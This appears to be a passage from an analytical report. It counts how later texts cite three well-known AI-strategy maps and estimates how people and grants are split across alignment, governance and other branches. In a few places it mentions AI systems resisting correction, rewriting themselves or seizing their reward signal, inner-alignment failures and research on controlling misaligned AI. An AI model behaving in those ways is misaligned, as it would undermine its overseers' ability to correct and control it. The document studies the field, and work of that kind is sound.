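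## How often do later citations drop the other branches?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often people cite the three maps for alignment and leave out the other branches, so claims that this is common or rare rest on impressions.

The nearest published count measures collaboration between researchers rather than what later citations leave out. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Over 80% of the collaborations were within either AI safety or AI ethics. Researchers who never write with the other group may hear less about its problems, but they could still describe Christiano's tree accurately.

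*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is closer in method. It sets out a protocol for drawing a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers from four research areas and having two people each answer five yes-or-no questions about every paper. The questions are about research practices, and none of the papers in the pilot had independent verification. Someone could sort citations of the maps in the same way.

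### Four kinds of citation

Web searches for the maps' titles, authors and branch names found nine texts by people other than the maps' authors whose use of a map is clear enough to classify. Six use Christiano's tree, three use Dafoe's work, and none uses Karnofsky's ranking or list of issues as a map. This is far short of ten texts per map, but the nine include papers, forum posts, an abandoned draft and a course reading.

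There are four kinds of citation to look for:

- **Whole map:** the author describes all the main branches.
- **Alignment as one part:** the author presents alignment as one of several problems without describing the whole map.
- **Partial citation:** the author uses the map for its alignment branch and does not mention the others.
- **Sufficiency misattribution:** the author credits the map with the claim that solving alignment is enough.

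Shah's 2019 summary of Christiano's tree clearly keeps the other branches. Its title includes all three boxes from the top row, and he comments on each of them.

### Koch's version of the tree

Jack Koch also kept the whole tree. In 2020 he wrote up for others the mental map of alignment that had helped him see how each new paper might help AI go well. He started from Christiano's tree, which he included for comparison, and stressed that his version was only marginally different.

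Koch first asks what the tree is for. Avoiding extinction is necessary but not sufficient for humanity to flourish, so a researcher who cares only about extinction will value the branches differently from one who wants the best possible outcome. He credits Critch and Krueger with showing him that work on competence may increase the danger even though the best outcome requires it.

Koch then spends about 150 words on competence. He points out that most AI research already aims to make systems more capable, so this is generally not where an extra researcher would help most. He spends about 115 words on coping with impacts, which he calls "mostly outside the scope of our discussion", but he writes that good governance will be critical and notes that paying the alignment tax is partly a matter of governance too. The two passages make up about 5% of the post, which is well over 5,000 words long.

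That percentage is slightly unfair to Koch, because he moved some of the material on coping. He put alignment under a new box called "delegation", which covers all cases where people hand tasks to AI systems, with aligning one system to one person as a special case. He made this change mainly because systems that are each aligned with their own users can still do harm together. In Christiano's tree, that problem falls under coping. Koch wrote only briefly about it, partly because there was little existing work to discuss.

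His other new box is "deconfusion research", which means clarifying a concept enough that people can think about it without constantly talking nonsense. An example is working out what it means for a machine to have a goal. The answer would not make any system safe by itself, but without it researchers might be trying to solve the wrong problem.

The rest of the post is mostly about the alignment branch. Koch compares several definitions of alignment and changes one of Christiano's labels. Christiano would call it a failure of inner alignment when a system learns the wrong goal in training, like the delivery robot that heads for the end of the corridor. Koch calls this a failure of "objective robustness" and uses "inner alignment" only for systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. If the robot had only picked up a habit of heading down corridors, it would still end up in the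 wrong place, but Koch would not call that a failure of inner alignment.

Koch also describes how people might train AI to do tasks that no human teacher understands. In one proposal, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of an AI, and combines their answers. The next AI learns to imitate the person and the copies working together, and the process repeats. In another, two AI systems debate and a person judges which one won.

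He was puzzled by Christiano's box for deduction, because if a theorem prover follows its rules correctly, any trouble must come from the axioms or rules people chose. Shah replied that choosing them badly is still a problem. Shah added that a system that only proves theorems is probably harmless because it takes no high-impact actions, not because anyone has aligned it.

Koch writes that Christiano's diagram makes it clear that aligned AI is not sufficient for AI to go well, and in a footnote he calls it misguided to use "alignment" for the whole project. Although most of his long post covers one branch, it therefore doesn't mislead readers about the rest of the diagram.

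### Taking one idea from the tree

The EA Forum's reference entry on the alignment tax takes only one distinction from Christiano's talk, between paying the tax and reducing it. It does not mention competence or coping, although it links to a separate entry on AI governance.

The person who proposed the entry called the talk the standard source on the tax at the time, but noted that it was long and that the tax was "only one part" of it. They wanted the entry to be a shorter, encyclopedia-style source that covered only the tax.

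*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the talk similarly. The paper is about getting safe help from AI systems that make predictions, and it cites Christiano when arguing that such an approach must not impose too high an alignment tax. It then considers separately how hard the system would be to build and whether it would be powerful enough to compete with others. Christiano's views on coping would add nothing to that argument.

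A commenter on an online forum even used a narrow quotation to prevent a misunderstanding. Someone had said they were very sceptical that abstract work on decision theory would solve alignment, and the commenter feared readers would think earlier researchers had expected such work to fix deep learning systems. The commenter explained that those researchers had focused on developing new kinds of AI that would be easier to align, and quoted the part of Christiano's talk about that approach.

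The fourth partial citation is harder to judge. Nanda, in *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, praises Christiano's breakdown as one of the "excellent overviews of the field", meaning AI alignment. That description is too narrow, because the top box of Christiano's tree is "make AI go well". But nearly all the tree's detail is under alignment, and a reader learning about that field would find it useful.

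Nanda asks what people need to do to make the development of advanced AI safer, and gives five kinds of answer:

- addressing particular threats
- planning how to build safe systems
- doing work that seems useful in many scenarios
- clarifying concepts
- bringing more people into the field

None of the five is governance, although one of the threats Nanda lists is Critch's worry that people with many powerful AI systems will fail to coordinate. Nanda partly published the document as a draft, then abandoned it, and he marks it as extremely out of date. A later introduction for newcomers, based mostly on Nanda's scheme, adds a sixth heading for AI governance, so later adaptations can add branches that the original left out.

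### When citations of Dafoe leave out safety

With Dafoe's agenda, the branch most likely to disappear may be the one on AI safety.

Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, describe all three of Dafoe's clusters, so theirs is a whole-map citation. They wanted to add a subfield about how governments make policy. For example, if someone proposes a surveillance system to stop people from building superintelligence, researchers can ask whether it would be a good policy. Perry and Uuk also want them to ask whether a legislature would pass it, what the final version would look like, and whether officials would later use it for something else.

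To show that this subject was missing, they had to describe what the agenda already contained. By then, Dafoe himself had added policy as a fourth cluster in the January 2019 slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published.

Perry and Uuk describe the technical landscape as the study of what AI can do and what its limits are, without mentioning that it includes AI safety. They present safety as a separate field beside governance, concerned with misalignment and the control of advanced AI. Dafoe's own footnote also treats safety and governance as separate categories. Readers still learn that the problem exists, but not that Dafoe's map places safety within the technical landscape.

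Dafoe's abstract may explain why later descriptions leave out safety. The Future of Humanity Institute version says the technical landscape is about the "technical inputs, possibilities, and constraints for AI", so an accurate paraphrase will leave out safety. The 2019 slides list "capabilities, mapping, forecasting, safety" under the same heading. Adding the word "safety" to the abstract might have kept that branch in later descriptions.

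A governance course instead drops the alignment material and keeps some of the other branches. Its reading for the fourth week is only the sections of Dafoe's agenda on international security and ideal governance. That is a sensible choice for a class on international politics, and the students may well read about safety in another week.

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) keeps misalignment as one of Dafoe's four sources of risk, though it seems to take the four from his 2020 essay. Alignment is also the third of the paper's own ten problems. The paper describes a "greater alignment problem" that remains even if researchers can make a system try to do what people intend. Many developers must then adopt the method, someone must detect misaligned systems built by others, and systems that are individually aligned must not cause harm together.

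Christiano would put some of this under paying the alignment tax and some under coping. A survey that counted only branch names would miss it, because the other branches are included under the name "alignment".

### The counts

| Kind | Christiano's tree | Dafoe's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map | Shah; Koch | Perry and Uuk | 3 |
| Alignment as one part | None | *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* | 1 |
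| Partial citation | EA Forum; *Conditioning Predictive Models*; Nanda; a forum comment | None | 4 |
| Sufficiency misattribution | None | None | 0 |
| Governance sections only | None | A course reading | 1 |

Four of the six texts that use Christiano's tree are partial citations. Even if the six were a random draw from all such texts, the overall share of partial citations could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

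These texts are not a random sample, because search engines index forum posts poorly and many texts are not freely available. The search terms also affect the results. Shah's summary turned up in a search for the names of the branches, which favors texts that mention them, while a search for "alignment tax" is more likely to find texts that use only that idea. Running more searches of one kind could produce almost any ratio. Nobody has independently checked the sorting, and another reader might put Nanda's draft in a different row.

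A citation database can show, for example, that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites Dafoe's agenda, but somebody has to read the citing sentence to learn whether it describes one cluster or three. If about 8% of citations were seriously wrong, a researcher would need a random sample of roughly 300 to measure that rate to within 3 percentage points. There may not be that many texts that cite Christiano's tree.

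Karnofsky's writings are the hardest to count because he never drew one map covering all the branches. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several of his pieces, including one on ideal governance, a "playbook" for reducing the risk from misaligned AI, and one on commitments companies could make in advance. Because these are separate pieces, someone who cites only the playbook has not dropped the governance branch from a shared map.

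In *High-level hopes for AI alignment* on Cold Takes, Karnofsky cites his "most important century" series only for the claim that AI could speed up science and bring an unfamiliar future sooner than most people imagine. *Advanced AI governance* also uses the phrase, under estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, in an argument about how likely it is that people alive today live in such an unusual century. Neither use is about which branches AI strategy should have.

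### When does an omission mislead?

A source can cite a tree for one concept without making any claim about the rest of the tree. For example, what the EA Forum entry says about the two ways of dealing with the alignment tax is true whether or not the reader knows about competence and coping.

An omission is more serious when the missing part limits the claim. In 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a short letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who had received opioid painkillers. By 2017 it had more than 600 citations, and fewer than 20% of them mentioned that the patients were in hospital. Many people came to believe that opioids were safe for patients in general, which contributed to the opioid epidemic. A citation could repeat the letter's finding and still mislead, because the finding did not apply to people taking the drugs at home for months.

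The corresponding mistake with Christiano's tree would be to cite it for the importance of alignment and conclude that an aligned AI will be good for the world. That conclusion also depends on the tree's branch for coping, though a claim about how much performance a developer loses by making a system safe does not.

The purpose of a text also matters. An online bibliography's AI-generated abstract of Christiano's talk covers intent alignment, competence, the alignment tax, and outer and inner alignment, but not coping. Each sentence might be acceptable in a paper about alignment, but readers expect an abstract to cover all the main parts, so the omission gives them a wrong idea of the tree. The same bibliography's abstract of Shah's summary of the talk, *A framework for thinking about how to make AI go well*, includes all three branches.

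None of the nine texts attributes to a map the view that alignment is enough. The title of *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) shows that people still discuss that view. But the paper's title is not evidence that anyone has misread Christiano, Dafoe or Karnofsky, because people can argue against an idea that none of the mapmakers held.

### Citation errors in medicine

Medical researchers have studied for decades how often authors misrepresent the works they cite. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 citations against their sources. They estimate that 16.9% of the citations were wrong in some way and 8.0% were seriously wrong.

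In a serious citation error, the source usually does not support the claim at all. For example, one author wrote that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but cited works that did not mention the syndrome. In a minor error, the source still supports the main claim, as when another author wrote of "42 patients" but the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

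Many of the studies also counted it as an error to cite a review article for a finding that came from somebody else's research. These secondary citations made up an estimated 5.3%. They deny the original researchers credit, and earlier work found that they are often inaccurate.

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier review by the same researchers, gave a higher total error rate of 25.4%, with 11.9% serious. Authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average, but some studies report only the number of references, which makes the error rate look higher than it is. For example, 20 errors among 100 references looks like a rate of 20%, but it is about 13% if authors cited those references 156 times. Baethge and Jergas adjusted for this in 2025, and the same adjustment lowered their 2015 estimate to 17.0%. They found no improvement in accuracy over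 time.

The results also vary so much that Baethge and Jergas calculate a new study could plausibly find a total error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. They found few checks of editorials and informal publications, so the medical figures are weak evidence about forum posts. They also excluded studies of citations to a single paper, because researchers may pick a paper they already know people misquote. A study of three famous AI maps would have the same weakness.

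Most partial citations would not count as errors under the medical definitions. The EA Forum entry, for example, makes an accurate claim and cites a source that supports it. The medical rate for serious errors is a better comparison for sufficiency misattribution. If 8% of citations of the maps made that mistake, a random sample of nine would contain no examples about 47% of the time. So the zero in the table isn't evidence that people who write about AI cite more carefully than doctors do.

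MIDAS's *Citation Fidelity*, from a data institute at the University of Michigan, describes a much larger check of citations, covering 30 million pairs of citing and cited papers. The software first finds the sentences that report a result from another paper and sets aside those that cite it only as background. It then finds the matching claim in the original and measures how faithfully the later version conveys it. Setting aside background citations is useful for the maps too, because an author who mentions Christiano in passing has not tried to describe his tree.

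The study found that authors cite freely available papers more faithfully than paywalled ones. All three maps are free to read, so paywalls can't explain why people leave out branches.

### Why branches fall out

Authors tend to describe a whole map when they want to change it. Koch wanted to add boxes to the tree, and Perry and Uuk wanted to add a subfield to the agenda, so they had to show what was already there. Most people who cite a work only want to use it, and they cite only the part they need, so partial citations could be very common even if nobody misunderstood the tree.

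Christiano also gave people much more to borrow on alignment than on coping. His alignment branch includes the alignment tax, two ways of dealing with it, and outer and inner alignment, but the box for coping has nothing below it. Someone writing about unemployment or war would find little there to use and would do better to cite Dafoe.

Links can have the same effect. The proposal for the EA Forum entry links directly to the alignment tax section of Koch's map. A reader who follows the link lands well below the short passages on competence and coping and may never scroll up to them.

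Short descriptions of an agenda can drop its branches too, even when they aren't citations in later work. GovAI's web page for Dafoe's agenda describes it as offering a framework, a list of important questions and references, but names none of the three clusters into which Dafoe divides the field. An AI-generated abstract of the agenda lists challenges including lost jobs, inequality, privacy, national security and safety, but mentions neither the clusters nor alignment.

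An idea can also lose its origin. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) attributes the alignment tax to three machine-learning papers from 2021 and 2022. It treats the tax as the harm that training a model to suit people's preferences does to its performance on other language tasks. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), the tax has become a formula:

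Δ<sub>tax</sub> = Φ(θ<sub>pre</sub>) − Φ(θ<sub>safe</sub>)

Here Φ is a model's score on a set of general tests, θ<sub>pre</sub> is the model before safety training and θ<sub>safe</sub> is the model afterwards. If the score falls from 80 to 76, the tax is 4. This definition is useful for engineers who want to reduce the loss, but it leaves out who might accept a loss of 4 points and what would persuade them, which was half of what Christiano said about the tax. A student who learns the term from such papers will not know that the tree also had a branch for paying the tax.

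These losses accumulate with each retelling. If each author who retells an idea has an 80% chance of keeping a particular branch, and nobody goes back to the original, the chance that the branch is still there after three retellings is 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 51%.

A writer can acknowledge the other branches in a few words. In a post about AI takeover, Karnofsky notes in brackets that there are other risks and that the post covers only this one. The title of his playbook includes the words "focused on misaligned AI". One reader replied that the playbook did not address the danger that AI might speed up technology faster than people acquire the wisdom to make good choices about it. The reader could see from the title that this danger was outside the playbook's subject.

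## Did people and money go to the other branches?

A branch can still have many people working on it after papers stop citing it. In September 2025, by a rough estimate, about 1,100 people worked full time at organisations concerned with AI safety, with about 600 doing technical research and 500 working on governance, policy, advocacy and other non-technical problems. The same person's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. If both estimates are about right, the non-technical share rose from 25% to 45% in three years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field works only on alignment.

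### How good are the headcounts?

The 2025 figures are sums of guesses about 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations. The estimator found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and judged how many people at each worked on safety. The lists contain some plain mistakes, such as Apart Research appearing twice on the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40.

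Readers pointed out other problems. The list has 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the number at about 18, and thought the method also missed many Chinese groups and many academics who work on safety without using the label. The non-technical list has 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI. These corrections would lower the non-technical share. Another reader mentioned a very large social science literature on governing AI, and counting its authors would raise the share.

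The AI companies are probably the largest source of error. The technical list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that the people working on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. If that flight carried 300 people, all of them technical researchers at those three companies, the technical total would rise from 620 to 835 and the non-technical share would fall from 44% to 37%.

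No comparable count seems to exist for 2026. The balance may shift back towards technical work, since research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish this year, compared with perhaps several hundred in governance and policy fellowships. Both numbers are rough, and many fellows will not find a job in the field.

### What the non-technical workers do

The non-technical list gives each organisation a label. Adding up the entries gives these totals:

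| Label | People | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 223 | European AI Office (50) |
| Research | 161 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25) |
| Advocacy | 79 | Pause AI (20) |
| Forecasting | 20 | Epoch AI (20) |
| Watchdogs and support for whistleblowers | 6 | AI Whistleblower Initiative (5) |

These labels describe kinds of work, whereas the maps mostly divide the subject by problem. An official who makes a company test its models for dangerous behaviour is getting it to pay the alignment tax, so Christiano's tree would put that official in the alignment branch. An official who works on AI and unemployment would go under coping, but the list counts both as governance. So the 500 non-technical workers can't all be counted under coping, and the list doesn't give enough detail to divide them between the branches.

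The technical total is just as mixed. About 100 of the 620 people work at METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which the list labels evaluation groups. Much of their work fits Dafoe's heading for assessing AI progress, or the threat assessment that Karnofsky wanted alongside alignment. Another 11 people work on how several AI systems behave together, a problem that Critch thought alignment researchers were neglecting.

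Competence has no row in either list because ordinary AI developers do most of the work on it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* gives some idea of the scale. The twelve conferences it covers published 102,329 papers, and only 6,442 of them, about 6%, passed its filter for safety or ethics. A large part of the rest is about making AI systems better at something, so competence has by far the most people working on it of any box in Christiano's top row.

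### Where the grants went

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of this work. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a wider total for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", which rose from $168 million to $351 million. The organisation expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

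If the smaller figures are part of the larger ones, technical safety received 27% of the money in 2024 and 45% in 2025. Technical grants more than tripled, while everything else grew by about 60%, from $122 million to $194 million. Funding shifted towards technical research over the same period that people, judging by the headcounts, had been shifting away from it.

Both trends can be real. Technical researchers need computing power, and funders have to compete with AI companies to hire them, so a million dollars may pay for fewer technical researchers than policy analysts. Coefficient Giving also attributes the increase partly to changes in AI. More capable models had made safety experiments easier, and by early 2025 the main shortages were of money and talent, no longer of useful things to study.

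Some of the remaining $194 million paid for security rather than governance, and Coefficient Giving uses its field-building programme to train people for technical alignment, forecasting, governance, information security and the economics of AI, so one grant to a summer school may produce both an alignment researcher and a Senate adviser. The description of the $351 million doesn't mention governance grants, so it is unclear whether the total includes all of them. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, uses the organisation's public database to put its AI safety grants for 2025 at about $400 million. On that figure, the technical share would be 39%.

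No published split exists for 2026, but the largest grants that Coefficient Giving chose to mention lean towards technical work:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving
- more than $70 million recommended for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned
- $68 million recommended for Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress
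- $10 million for an institute to get leading mathematicians working on AI safety

Nearly four-fifths of this money is for technical safety. But a funder picks such examples to impress readers, and policy groups rarely need $160 million, so the list is weak evidence of where the many smaller grants went. The organisation had also just hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

Other funders have different priorities. By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the philanthropic money in 2025 but may supply just over half in 2026. The bulletin's compiler expected about $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose AI resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, planned to give $100 million and focuses on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation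 between them. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, among other things. Most of these priorities belong under coping or under Karnofsky's heading for speed. Many of the bulletin's numbers are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another.

Grants for coping can also come from budgets outside AI safety. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), a notice for its researchers, describes a call from Coefficient Giving that offers $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The call covers research and policy but not the development of new AI tools. A total of AI safety grants would not include this money, though even $30 million is only 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this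 year.

Philanthropy is also only part of the spending. Governments pay the staff of the European AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute, and AI companies pay their own safety researchers.

### What safety papers study

Academic papers give a different picture, because much of the literature uses "safety" differently. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers. It started with 2,666 papers from two databases and 117 found by following references from influential works, then excluded those that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use.

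The papers were sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as blurred pictures or wrong training labels that make an image classifier fail. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes AI systems resisting correction, rewriting themselves or seizing control of their reward signal. Research on goals that conflict with human preferences falls mainly into another group, on weak control over AI systems.

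A classifier that fails on blurred pictures belongs under competence on Christiano's tree, so the largest group in this literature is about a different branch from the one people at alignment organisations usually have in mind. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than preventing existential catastrophe and continues an older tradition of safety engineering.

The review's search terms made part of this result likely. A paper had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is the standard word for a system that copes with noise. A paper on arms control or the rights of digital minds might contain none of the three. The search also ended in November 2023, before much of the recent growth, and left out forums such as LessWrong, where much alignment research first appears. The review is good evidence that engineers publish a lot on reliability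 under the name of safety, but it isn't a reliable measure of how little work is done on governance.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* covers a later period and includes ethics papers as well as safety papers. Of its 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. Ethics here mainly means fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. If that counts as coping with AI's impacts, the conferences publish about as much on coping as on safety.

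That is a generous reading, because a hiring program that wrongly rejects women may just be bad at judging applicants, which is a failure of competence. Christiano, Dafoe and Karnofsky were also mostly concerned with much more powerful systems, though Dafoe included fairness on his 2019 slides.

Besides finding few collaborations between the two fields, the study found that only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field were connected within five steps through chains of co-authors, compared with 21.5% when the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random among the same authors. The study also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains linking safety to ethics. This is weaker evidence of a gap, because the figure was still 52.9% after shuffling. A few researchers in any field have a great many co-authors, which mostly explains why the chains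 run through so few people.

Researchers are also less divided between the two fields than the scarcity of joint work suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had matched keywords from both fields. But sharing a keyword takes much less effort than sharing a project, and authors with more papers have more chances to match both lists.

### Branches with few workers

The emptiest branches are easier to find by counting the people who work on them. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post, says that work on how a few people might use aligned AI to rule everyone else is done mostly by Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI, with scattered efforts elsewhere. The 2025 headcount lists eight people at Forethought and two at Formation Research, and it omits EuroSafeAI. The post's writer belongs to EuroSafeAI and so has some reason to stress how neglected the subject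 is, but even five times as many people would be few compared with 600.

Adding more people may not help yet. Although the problem ranks highly, 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* advises most readers to keep it in mind and work on something else. Badly executed plans could backfire, and the field is too young to have many good plans.

Digital minds were in a similar position in 2024, when 80,000 Hours' *Is understanding the moral status of digital minds a pressing world problem* described an emerging challenge without a full field devoted to it. Since then, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund have set up the Digital Sentience Consortium. *Digital Minds in 2025* lists its grants for research fellowships, people changing careers, and projects on law, governance and institutions in a world with digital minds. The same review mentions a Berkeley workshop for about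 30 of the field's key thinkers, which suggests the field is small. Legal status is only one of the field's subjects, so even fewer people must be working on the voting rights that Karnofsky worried about.

The headcount has no label for ideal governance, one of the three parts of Dafoe's map. Forethought's work probably comes closest. Many philosophers and political theorists study what a good society would look like, but few of them would turn up in a search for AI safety organisations. EA Funds includes governance after AGI arrives in the main purpose of its new Transformative AI Fund. It expects grants for "flourishing futures" and digital sentience to be a small minority.

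A shortage of grantmakers may keep these branches small. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals in May 2026 so that its staff could spend more time finding founders for projects that did not yet exist. Finding founders takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant. A branch with no organisations needs founders, so starting one takes a lot of staff time even when money is plentiful.

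### Did the maps move anyone?

Non-technical work grew faster from about 2023, five years after Dafoe's agenda and four after Christiano's tree. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and governments' sudden demand for advice about AI are a simpler explanation than a delayed response to two documents. The number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. Dafoe's agenda helped establish the term, but people can use the term without having read the agenda.

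The mapmakers could also influence the field more directly. Dafoe ran GovAI, which accounts for about 40 people in the headcount and, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), had its most productive research year yet. Karnofsky helped run the largest funder. Both organisations might have hired much the same people without the maps, so staff and grant totals cannot show how much of the influence came from a map and how much from its author.

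The way funders divide their work is only slightly more informative. Coefficient Giving has a technical safety team and put out a separate *Request for Proposals* for governance, with topics ranging from technical governance to law and international coordination. This looks more like Dafoe's division into safety and governance than like Christiano's top row, but anyone dividing applicants by skill would do the same.

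Some evidence suggests that strategy documents are hard to turn into grants. Three of Coefficient Giving's longest-serving strategists, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, left in 2025. In a letter about that year, its chief executive was glad that other organisations could now support such work, but felt a growing need for researchers who could turn it into a plan for making grants. The chief executive described the gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan as "large".
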